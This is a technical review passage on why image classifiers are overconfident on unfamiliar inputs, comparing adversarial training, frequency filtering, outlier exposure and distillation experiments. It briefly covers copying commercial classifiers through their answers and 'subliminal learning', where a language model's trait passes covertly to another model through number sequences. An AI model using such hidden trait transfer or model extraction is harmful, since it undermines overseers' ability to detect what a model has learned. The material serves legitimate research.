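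In another experiment, the second copy contained the same change flipped left to right. Flipping it kept the strength of the change but broke its alignment with the photograph. People still favoured the unflipped version. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Some of the changes followed edges in the photograph, and people were more likely to choose copies whose changes contained stronger edges. Part of the effect may therefore come from faint but visible outlines.

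These results make it harder to separate visible cues from imperceptible patterns. A person may see only noise in a photograph and still choose slightly differently because of it. The same pattern can therefore count as imperceptible when researchers ask people what they notice, but not when they measure what people choose.

People can also be sensitive to a pattern without relying on it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such patterns to categorise things even if they could recognise the patterns. The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that they mostly would not. When people only had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even when the alteration was 16 brightness levels, because the visible object outweighed the faint change.

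## What happens to confidence when imperceptible patterns are removed

People mostly go by the visible object even when a faint pattern points to another class. Adversarial training pushes a network to do the same, because it penalises reliance on features that a small change can reverse. Andrew Ilyas says in *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, that this training forces a network to ignore information that would help it classify. If that information also causes confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, adversarially trained networks should make fewer of those errors.

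### Seventy-one pairs of networks

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, each with an ordinary network of the same design. Most of the pairs classified CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 pictures, and a few classified ImageNet pictures. They measured average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, on unaltered pictures and under two attacks. The PGD attack uses the network's weights to compute a harmful change, while the Squares attack tries random changes until the answer flips.

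The ordinary networks were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, and the adversarially trained networks were generally less confident in both. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right, but the adversarially trained networks were not.

Networks with adversarial training were less confident than those with ordinary training, but on unaltered pictures their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. For one network design, the AUROC was 0.896 with ordinary training and 0.852 with adversarial training.

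The calibration figures are harder to use. On CIFAR-10, the average calibration error was 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. But a network that is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 0.99 should have an error of about 0.04, so 0.67 is too high for networks that are both accurate and highly confident. On CIFAR-100, the averages were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30.

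Grabinski and colleagues used the Squares attack as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs and also tested CIFAR-10 pictures with 19 kinds of distortion, such as fog and blur. The robust networks were generally much less confident in their wrong answers on the distorted pictures. But all of these pictures showed known classes, so the study didn't measure how confident a robust network would be about an object it had never learned to name, such as a bicycle.

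### Smaller logits or less evidence

Adversarial training could lower confidence just by shrinking the logits, without removing any particular pattern. The network keeps misclassifying some of its altered training images, which limits the logit growth seen in ordinary training.

Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 8 on a picture it gets right and 4 on one it gets wrong. Its confidences are 0.9997 and 0.98. Halving every logit lowers them to 0.98 and 0.88. Confidence in the wrong answer has dropped by ten points, although the network still uses the same features.

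Researchers can check for this by using temperature scaling to calibrate each network on familiar pictures before comparing their confidence on unfamiliar ones. The networks also need to have the same accuracy. A calibrated network that is right 85% of the time has an average confidence of 0.85 on familiar pictures, and it may well be less confident on unfamiliar ones than a network that is right 95% of the time. In one of the 71 pairs, accuracy was 95.3% with ordinary training and 84.9% with adversarial training. A fairer comparison would pair the adversarially trained network with an ordinary one of the same accuracy, perhaps a smaller network or one trained on fewer pictures. This would show whether losing fragile evidence lowers confidence more than losing any other evidence does.

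Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, applied the temperature control but did not match the networks' accuracy. The best temperature was 1.61 for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.11 for a network trained against changes of size 0.5. The ordinary network's logits needed more shrinking, as the explanation above predicts.

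The next table gives their results after this correction. The unfamiliar inputs for each network were four collections of photographs and two kinds of noise. "Weak" and "strong" mean training against changes of size 0.25 and 0.5.

| Network trained on | Adversarial training | Accuracy | Confidence on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.2% | 62.0% | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weak | 94.0% | 55.2% | 0.927 |
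| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 90.8% | 55.8% | 0.889 |
| House numbers | None | 97.3% | 61.5% | 0.969 |
| House numbers | Weak | 96.7% | 49.1% | 0.970 |
| House numbers | Strong | 94.4% | 67.1% | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5% | 51.1% | 0.840 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weak | 75.8% | 47.1% | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100 | Strong | 70.6% | 45.8% | 0.756 |

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from the house-number network with weak adversarial training, whose confidence on unfamiliar inputs fell by 12 points while its accuracy barely changed. But stronger adversarial training raised that confidence above its level under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, confidence fell by only four to seven points, and the AUROC got worse, so confidence became less useful for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

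Other details of training matter about as much. Augustin and colleagues also tested another group's CIFAR-10 network, which had been trained against changes of size 0.5. It matched the 90.8% accuracy of their own strongly trained network, but its confidence on unfamiliar inputs was 62.7%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's. They attribute their own network's better results partly to more aggressive random alterations of the training pictures.

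Imperceptible patterns could still play a larger role than these modest drops suggest, because adversarial training removes them imprecisely. For example, the frequency shortcuts described earlier are hard for people to notice but seem to withstand small changes, so adversarial training may not remove them. Adversarial training may also raise confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The article in Communications of the ACM reports that Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen's team found that completely different images can lead to the same prediction, and that adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this. A network that ignores more differences could more easily treat an unfamiliar object as a familiar one.

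The method is even less suitable for data other than images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often makes an image classifier's features easier for people to interpret, but robust features don't match human perception in the same way in other domains.

### Filtering out fine detail

Another approach is to remove patterns from the pictures themselves by filtering out some of their spatial frequencies, such as the high ones, which carry fine detail. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split pictures at a cutoff r:

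$$x_{\text{low}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(z\cdot \mathbf{1}[d\le r]\bigr),\qquad x_{\text{high}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(z\cdot \mathbf{1}[d> r]\bigr).$$

Here z is the picture rewritten as frequencies, d is each frequency's distance from the lowest one, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into a picture.

Researchers show eight CIFAR-10 pictures that a ResNet18 classified correctly both from the whole picture and from its high-frequency part, which people can barely see. The network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original. For these pictures, its answer depended on detail that people hardly notice. But the researchers selected the eight to illustrate this, and they found far fewer such cases when they split pictures by a different mathematical method.

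How accurately networks can classify pictures from fine detail depends on the test. When Wang, Wu and colleagues trained networks on only the high-frequency part of CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on whole pictures, accuracy was between 9% and 20%, where chance is 10%. Networks trained on only the low-frequency part reached 62% to 77%. The high-frequency networks were at a disadvantage because whole pictures contain strong low frequencies, which were missing from their training data. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered both the training and the test pictures in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Their networks reached more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet using nearly invisible high-frequency detail.

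So classifiers can learn a great deal from detail that people can't see. But "high frequency" is only a rough stand-in for "imperceptible". Yin and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet pictures blurred so heavily that they looked like simple blobs of colour, and these networks still reached more than 30% accuracy, so low-frequency patterns can also predict classes that people couldn't name from them. High frequencies, meanwhile, include the edges of visible things. When Wang, Wu and colleagues removed high frequencies from photographs given to an object detector, its score dropped from 35.6% to 27.5%, and they note that some small objects had become unclear to people too.

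Yin and colleagues had to amplify the filtered ImageNet pictures to make them visible on the page, so some of the detail was invisible because its contrast was low, and not only because it was fine.

Fragile features also exist at lower frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to added noise at all but the lowest frequencies. They argue that people should not expect removing fine detail, for instance by JPEG compression, to stop adversarial attacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues got results consistent with this when they smoothed the filters in a trained network's first layer so that it would respond less to fine detail. The network's accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network scored 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on unaltered pictures.

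Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that which frequencies matter to a network depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. A filter that removes the patterns one network uses may therefore leave another's intact.

Adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, which can hurt its performance. Yin and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures seen through simulated frosted glass from 57% to 80%, but lowered accuracy in simulated fog, which mostly changes the low frequencies, from 90% to 73%. Grabinski and colleagues found a similar pattern in confidence. Robust networks were usually better at telling right answers from wrong ones on distorted pictures, but worse when the distortion was fog or a change in brightness, contrast or colour saturation.

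These filtering experiments mainly measured accuracy. They show that fine, faint detail can affect a network's answers, but not how much of its confidence on unfamiliar objects comes from that detail.

### Teaching a network to doubt noise

Researchers can also lower confidence directly, without trying to stop the network from using fragile features. Hein and colleagues proposed two such methods alongside their theorem about ReLU networks. Both add noise images to the training set and penalise the network for being confident about them. The combined loss is

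$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Bigl[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k}\,\log p_k(u)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on labelled pictures. In the second, Z is a noise image, u is a version of it with each pixel value changed by at most ε, and p_k(u) is the network's probability for class k. This term is smallest when every class gets the same probability. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) sets ε = 0, so it uses the noise images unaltered. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) sets ε = 0.3 and searches around each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident. Half of the images in each training step were noise.

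The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks. "Adversarial noise" means noise that the researchers altered to raise confidence as much as possible.

| Input | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
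| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet pictures of other classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

With ACET, confidence on noise fell to the minimum of 0.100, while confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures did not change. The error rate on familiar pictures stayed about the same, at 8.9% for the ordinary network and 8.4% with ACET. The network could evidently recognise airplanes and birds without whatever had made it confident about noise.

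Lowering confidence on noise did not also lower it on CIFAR-100, which suggests that confidence on noise and on natural unfamiliar objects has at least partly separate causes. If one general fault, such as inflated logits, caused both, correcting it for noise should have reduced both. It is more likely that photographs of unfamiliar objects activate features the network needs for its known classes, and that noise images mostly do not, even those found by searching for the most misleading ones.

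Caution is warranted, partly because Hein and colleagues made the test noise in the same way as the training noise, so the network may just have learned to recognise that kind of image. It was also never penalised for confidence on pictures like those in CIFAR-100, so nothing in the training pushed it to change its answers on them. House numbers are natural photographs too, yet confidence on them fell by two-thirds.

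The ACET results for other networks suggest that the drop in confidence depends more on how closely an input resembles the training data than on whether the input is natural. A digit network trained with ACET became much less confident about pictures of clothing, from 0.654 to 0.239, but only slightly less confident about handwritten letters, from 0.821 to 0.752, which have strokes similar to those of digits. A house-number network's confidence on pictures of classrooms fell from 0.722 to 0.148, while the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on classrooms did not fall at all.

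We can't tell from any of this whether the shared features are visible, because visible fur and its accompanying faint patterns would usually appear in the same photographs.

### Lower confidence with the fragile features still in place

Outlier exposure works like CEDA but uses a large, varied collection of real pictures instead of noise. Augustin and colleagues compared it with adversarial training and with a version of ACET that also used real pictures. Their own method, RATIO, trains a network to resist small changes to familiar pictures and to stay unsure within a neighbourhood of unfamiliar ones:

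$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|z-x\|\le\epsilon_i}L(z,y)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[\max_{\|z-x'\|\le\epsilon_o}L(z,\text{uniform})\Bigr].$$

Here x is a familiar picture with label y, x′ is an unfamiliar one, and "uniform" means the same probability for every class. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. The attacks had a size of 0.5, and adversarial training and RATIO used changes of size 0.25 on familiar pictures.

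| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| ACET with real pictures | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

Outlier exposure halved the network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs but left the network as easy to attack as before, so a network can depend on fragile features and still have low confidence on most unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial training made the network much harder to attack but lowered that confidence by only seven points, so confidence can stay high even when a network largely stops depending on those features. These results are the strongest evidence here against the idea that fragile features alone determine a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

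This does not prove that imperceptible patterns play no part. Outlier exposure may train a network to ignore a misleading pattern whenever something else about the picture is unusual, so the pattern could still have caused the original confidence. The temperature control was also less exact for the network trained with outlier exposure. That training had lowered its confidence on familiar pictures so much that Augustin and colleagues had to multiply its logits by ten, and its calibration error afterwards was still 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary network.

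CIFAR-100 is again an exception to the average improvement. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 0.968 to 0.994 on house numbers and from 0.956 to 0.996 on classrooms, but the AUROC on CIFAR-100 went from 0.916 to 0.914. Even training on a huge range of real pictures did not help the network tell CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

Augustin and colleagues altered unfamiliar pictures step by step to make each network more confident in the class it had already chosen. The changes looked like noise for ordinary networks, but produced recognisable features of the class for adversarially trained and RATIO networks. The adversarially trained network was highly confident before any strong features were visible, while RATIO's confidence usually rose only once they had appeared. A network can therefore resist small changes and still be confident without evidence that people would accept.

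### Training on pictures between the classes

If unfamiliar objects get confident answers because they share features with known classes, the most useful training outliers should contain those features. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, made outliers of this kind. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and can rebuild it from them. They then used optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, to find boundaries between dissimilar training pictures in this compressed form. They blended pictures across those boundaries, rebuilt the blends as images, and trained the classifier to give every class the same probability on them.

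They also reran the earlier methods on a CIFAR-10 network. The table shows average confidence, and its last row gives the error rate on familiar pictures.

| Input | Ordinary | ACET | Outlier exposure | Blended pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 87.5% | 10.0% | 26.2% | 10.0% |
| Other noise | 85.6% | 64.7% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| House numbers | 84.2% | 82.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% | 64.8% |
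| Error on familiar pictures | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

This time ACET barely lowered confidence on house numbers, and it worked far better on one kind of noise than on the other. The original experiment's large drop on house numbers may therefore depend on details of the set-up. The CIFAR-100 result replicated better. Confidence stayed above 80% after training on either noise or a separate collection of real pictures.

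The blended pictures lowered confidence to 64.8%, which is still high for pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the blended pictures were also closer to CIFAR-10 than any other method's outliers. Both results fit the explanation based on shared features, but they don't show whether faint or visible patterns matter, because the autoencoder may have reproduced both.

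The benefit was smaller on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on blended pictures became less confident about all five collections of unfamiliar photographs, and its average confidence on one of them fell from 43.8% to 35.0%. But its error rate on familiar pictures rose from 23.9% to 26.4%. Its false positive rate at 95% true positives fell by less than four percentage points on four of the collections and rose slightly on the fifth. The network was still more confident about many unfamiliar photographs than about the familiar ones it was least sure of.

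## Whether confident errors can teach another network the real classes

If unfamiliar pictures get confident answers because they share features with the known classes, a network's errors on them should contain information about those classes. A second network could then learn the classes from the errors alone. A direct test would have five steps:

1. Train a network on real classes, such as the ten digits.
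2. Show it unaltered pictures of something else, such as clothing, and keep those it confidently calls a digit.
3. Label each of these pictures with that digit.
4. Train a new network on the labelled pictures only, from different random starting weights.
5. Test the new network on real digits.

If the first network's answers about clothing had nothing to do with digits, the new network should score about 10%, which is chance. A much higher score would mean that whatever makes the first network confidently label a coat "3" also helps to identify real 3s. Ilyas and colleagues used the same logic in their relabelling experiment, but they relied on adversarial changes to the pictures.

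A high score could also come from simple copying. Suppose a two-class network has no hidden layers and computes its logit gap directly from n pixels. If the second network receives the first one's full probabilities, each picture x gives one equation for the weights w and the constant b:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b.$$

In general, n + 1 pictures are enough to solve for every weight, even if all the pictures are noise. The copy would then classify real pictures as well as the original does, although the noise contained nothing resembling either class. Deep networks are much harder to reconstruct, and the top class alone (a "hard" label) gives far less information than the full probabilities. With ten classes, a hard label carries at most 3.3 bits. Training on hard labels is therefore a more informative test.

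The experiments below come close to this test, but none of them keeps only the confident errors.

### Learning from mistakes alone

Wallace reports two such experiments in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. In the first, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 so briefly that it classified only 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He relabelled the training pictures with its answers and removed those it had classified correctly, which left 18,768 pictures with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

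Engstrom and colleagues suggest how one network's errors could teach another the real classes. A weak network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels learns to associate green with "frog", which is wrong for the horse but helps it recognize real frogs.

The second experiment is the closest to the direct test. Wallace trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label the training pictures in FashionMNIST, which are small greyscale pictures of clothing. He kept only the network's top class for each picture, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the labelled clothing classified 91.0% of real digits correctly. This rose to 94.5% when he rescaled the clothing pictures using the digits' brightness statistics.

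So the digit network's answers about clothing depend on something that also distinguishes real digits. But Wallace kept the unsure answers as well as the confident ones, so the result doesn't show what the confident errors alone would teach. Both networks were also simple convolutional ones, and a network with a very different design might have learned less.

Wallace interprets both results as distillation, or training one network to copy the outputs of another. He illustrates this with 32 random points on a plane, each with a random label. A small network learned all 32 labels. He then moved the points slightly until the network mislabeled them, and trained a second network on the moved points with those wrong labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels, where guessing would average 16. No real pattern connected the points to their labels, so the second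 network must have learned the shape of the first network's decision boundary. The example is tiny, but it shows that a network trained on another's errors can recover original labels even when the data contain no real pattern.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that a modest number of labelled points cannot determine what a deep network computes, because the network has too much capacity. They cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. In their view, a student network copies the teacher's features, and those features help on real pictures only if they predict the class.

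### Unrelated photographs, graphics and noise

Later work on distillation better shows how much a student network can learn from unrelated pictures. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained a student to match a pet classifier's probabilities on photographs of food. The student then classified real pets with roughly 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% by chance.

*What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) used a wider range of pictures. The computer graphics were abstract patterns drawn by short programs, and the random shapes were flat coloured circles, squares and triangles. The teacher, a ResNet-50, supplied full probabilities, and the student, a ResNet-18, learned from them, starting from random weights. The table shows the student's accuracy on real pictures of the teacher's classes.

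| Student's training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 96.0% | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Computer graphics | 94.0% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Food photographs | 93.2% | 71.5% | 60.9% |
| Random shapes | 92.1% | 66.0% | 42.2% |
| Noise | 69.2% | 22.1% | 3.4% |
| Aircraft photographs | 11.4% | 23.0% | 6.5% |

The 69.2% result for noise weakens the reply to Wallace, because a student can evidently copy a good part of a CIFAR-10 network without any natural pictures. It also sets a baseline, since learning CIFAR-10 from an unrelated collection is weak evidence of shared patterns unless the student does much better than one trained on noise. Students trained on food or graphics easily beat this baseline, especially on the harder tasks, where students learned little or nothing from noise. Frank and Davis attribute the differences to lines, corners and texture,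 which noise lacks.

The aircraft photographs failed for another reason. The CIFAR-10 teacher put almost all of them into a few classes, so the student saw few examples of the others. When Frank and Davis used adversarial changes to push the photographs across the boundaries between classes, the student's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 88.1%. A network's confident errors may also leave out some classes entirely, as they did in the noise test by Goodfellow and colleagues, and a student can't learn a class missing from its labels. A low score in the direct test would therefore not prove that the errors were arbitrary.

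Frank and Davis also distorted the training pictures heavily and blended them in pairs. The teacher gave new probabilities for each version, so the students had more to learn from than a fixed set of unaltered pictures. Without the distortion and blending, training on the computer graphics gave only 31.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A low score can also mean that the teacher's answers on the student's training pictures are uninformative, even if the teacher is accurate on other pictures. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) used teachers trained to give misleading answers on pictures from one other source. One teacher was 90.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, but a student that learned only from its answers on the other source scored 10.6%.

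### Crops of one picture

Asano and Saeed (2021) went further in *The Augmented Image Prior* by using a single picture, such as a view of a busy city. They cut it into many small pieces, distorted them, and trained students with random starting weights on a teacher's answers to them. They also tested how much worse the students did when they received only the teacher's top class. The table also gives this comparison for Frank and Davis's computer graphics.

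| Student's pictures | Real classes | Full probabilities | Top class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops of one picture | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| Crops of one picture | CIFAR-100 | 68.7% | 60.8% |
| Crops of one picture | ImageNet | 69.0% | 43.8% |
| Computer graphics | CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 91.7% |

With ten classes, a student trained on only the teacher's top class did nearly as well as one trained on the full probabilities. With the thousand ImageNet classes, using only the top class cut the student's accuracy by over a third, to 43.8%, so much of what it had learned from the full probabilities came from the smaller ones. Even so, 43.8% is far above the 0.1% expected by chance. ImageNet students trained on crops of a noise image learned nothing, although a CIFAR-10 student trained on such crops reached 69.3%.

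The confidence scores suggest that teaching doesn't depend on confident errors. The student's confidence varied much more on real CIFAR-10 pictures than on the crops, and was extremely high for some of the real pictures. Asano and Saeed suggest that the student had learned many separate features of each class, and that a real object triggers them all at once. If so, the student could learn one of these features from a crop that gets only moderate confidence.

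Keeping only the confident errors could make the test harder to pass. Frank and Davis found that a student learning from unrelated pictures often needs information about where one class ends and another begins, and a confidence filter discards the pictures closest to those boundaries. A fair comparison would include a second student trained on the same number of low-confidence errors, with the same number for each class.

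When one network teaches another, success is better evidence for patterns in the data if the two have very different designs. Frank and Davis also trained ResNet-18 students on computer graphics, using either a ConvNeXt or a Vision Transformer as the teacher. The students reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the ConvNeXt and 83.3% with the Vision Transformer. On food photographs, they reached 56.4% and 72.6%, respectively. These students received the teachers' full probabilities, however, so copying may account for part of their accuracy.

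### Copying a classifier through its answers

Someone who wants to steal a commercial classifier may have access only to its answers, not its training pictures. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested whether random photographs would be enough to copy a classifier. They sent 60,000 ImageNet photographs to each of several classifiers and trained a copy of each on the probabilities it returned.

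A classifier of 200 bird species was 76.5% accurate, and its copy reached 68.0%, although only about 1% of the species were among the ImageNet classes. A classifier that graded eye disease from retinal scans was 58.1% accurate, and its copy reached 47.7%, compared with 20% by chance, although none of the five grades was an ImageNet class. Orekondy and colleagues mention that the original eye disease classifier was confident about all the images, so this is the closest case here to learning from confident errors.

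They also tested hard labels, on a classifier of 256 kinds of object. The copies kept 76% to 84% of the original's accuracy. But 42% of the 256 kinds were also ImageNet classes, so many of the labels may have been correct.

The main weakness is that the originals and the copies all started from weights trained on ImageNet. The copies already had features much like the originals' and mainly had to learn how to combine them. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes a later re-test in which copying between different designs worked well, provided both networks were pretrained. In Orekondy and colleagues' main experiments, both networks also had the same design, ResNet-34, so they may have started from exactly the same weights.

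### Learning digits from noise

Shared starting weights let a student network learn the classes from pictures and labels that contain no evidence of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

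The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that match no class. The teacher trains on real digits, using only the ten digit outputs. Its three extra outputs change too, because they depend on the same internal layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights. It trains only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs, so it never receives a digit, a label or a digit probability. Yet the students classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, with individual runs between 26.3% and 76.0%.

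The explanation lies in how training changes the weights. Let L_copy be the loss for matching the extra outputs and L_digit the loss on real digits. A small step of size η that reduces the first changes the second by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{digit}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{digit}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{copy}},$$

where each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point even slightly the same way, learning the extra outputs also improves digit recognition. Kitkana and Arora found that they did so in 78% of steps. The average cosine between them was only 0.0075, but the small gains added up. When the researchers removed the shared part of the gradient at every step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

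The network's design suggests why the shared start is so important. Training the student to match the extra outputs leaves its final weights for the ten digits at their starting values. The teacher's digit weights began at the same values, so its training shaped its internal features to work with them. As the student's features move towards the teacher's, its untrained digit weights can therefore make some use of them. If the student started with different weights, its digit outputs would have no such connection to the teacher's features, and we would expect it to score about 10%.

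Follow-up work hasn't settled the mechanism. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calculates, for the same setup, how an update on a noise image changes the student's answer for a real digit. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students that could change only the constants added in each layer stayed near chance, so the effect seems to need changes to the weights that multiply the activations.

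Language models show a related effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a model told to be obsessed with cats writes number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquires the obsession. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the effect was stronger after random noise was added to the weights. That suggests the signal may depend on chance details of one network's weights, though the study covered only two models and leaves open whether the noise was the cause.

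Subliminal learning can't explain the results of Wallace, Frank and Davis or Asano and Saeed, because their students started from new random weights. It could have contributed to the copies made by Orekondy and colleagues. Any version of the direct test would need a student with different starting weights from the teacher's, and preferably a different design.

### What kind of pattern the student learned

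Even a clear success would not show whether people can see the pattern that the student learned. A dress with a narrow waist has roughly the outline of an 8, so Wallace's second network may have learned digits from shapes that anyone could point out. It may equally have learned them from faint details along the edges of the clothing, and his results would look the same in both cases.

The random shapes are weak evidence that the student learns from visible features. They had no surface texture, yet a student trained on them reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so this kind of learning doesn't require fine texture within objects. But sharp edges also contain fine detail, and the student received the teacher's full probabilities for heavily distorted and blended versions of the shapes. It could have used those probabilities to copy the teacher's sensitivity to patterns that people would miss.

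## An experiment that would separate the explanations

It would help to run several tests on the same confident errors, such as retraining a student network, asking people to guess a network's answer and testing a robust network. Each test alone can give a result that fits more than one explanation, but the main explanations predict different combinations of results.

### Four explanations, five measurements

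The table compares four explanations. In the first, the softmax and the training loss turn a weak preference for a class into near-certainty. In the other three, the network responds respectively to a visible cue, an imperceptible pattern that predicts the class in the training data, and a quirk of its training. The entries describe tendencies, so some pictures will not fit them.

| Measurement | Output arithmetic and loss | Visible cue | Imperceptible pattern | Network-specific quirk |
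|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature norm, compared with familiar pictures of equal confidence | Larger | Similar | Similar | No clear prediction |
| Answer after slight noise or blur | Usually the same | Usually the same | Often different | Often different |
| Independently trained networks choose the same wrong class | About as often as chance | Much more often than chance | More often than chance, mainly after similar training | About as often as chance |
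| Robust network, matched for temperature and accuracy | Still confident | Still confident | Less confident than a matched ordinary network | No more confident than a matched ordinary network |
| People guess the network's answer | At chance | Above chance | At chance | At chance |

The prediction about feature norm follows from Pearce and colleagues' formula, in which confidence depends on the norm and on how well the features match the chosen class, measured by the cosine. In the earlier ten-class example, a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 gave a confidence of 0.9996. The formula multiplies the norm by the sum of the cosine and 1/9, here 10 × 1.01 = 10.1. If the cosine is 0.3, that sum falls to 0.41, so the norm has to be about 25 to give the same confidence. An unusually large norm therefore suggests that confidence is high because of the norm, despite a poor match.

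### Collecting the errors

The experiment would have five steps:

1. Train ten or more ordinary networks from different starting weights, including several designs and training methods. Add an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one with the same accuracy, and set every network's temperature on familiar pictures.
2. Gather natural pictures of things outside the known classes. Choose them by subject or source, without looking at how any network responds.
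3. Inspect every picture and remove those that contain a known class.
4. Keep the pictures to which one ordinary network gives at least 95% confidence. Repeat this with each of the other ordinary networks as the selector.
5. Run the five measurements on these pictures, and on familiar pictures with the same confidence.

ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that its makers filtered with a ResNet-50, shows why step 2 matters. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on this collection, and ResNet-50 did worst. Using pictures chosen to fool one network would make quirks look more common than they are.

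Without step 3, many of the answers counted as errors would be correct. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random pictures from each of the collections commonly used as unfamiliar inputs for ImageNet networks. It found known classes in 59.5% of the pictures from a collection of places, 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O and 2.5% from a plant collection. Pictures labelled "table knife" often included a plate, and "striped" textures often showed a zebra. In one collection of animals, plants and fungi, over 85% of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures that a strong detector accepted as familiar contained a known class.

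Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner collection of 5,879 pictures in 64 unfamiliar classes. They checked every picture themselves, with a network's five most likely classes displayed as a reminder, and dropped the doubtful ones. They chose the classes partly for their difficulty, so the collection can't show how common confident errors are in general. It would still be a good starting point for comparing the causes of those errors.

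Step 4 introduces a bias because choosing pictures by one network's confidence favours that network's quirks, so every other network will seem less confident by comparison. The robust network therefore has to be compared with the ordinary network of equal accuracy, on pictures chosen without using either of them. If both lose confidence, the first network's quirks are a likely cause, but if only the robust one does, fragile patterns are more likely.

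### Agreement beyond chance

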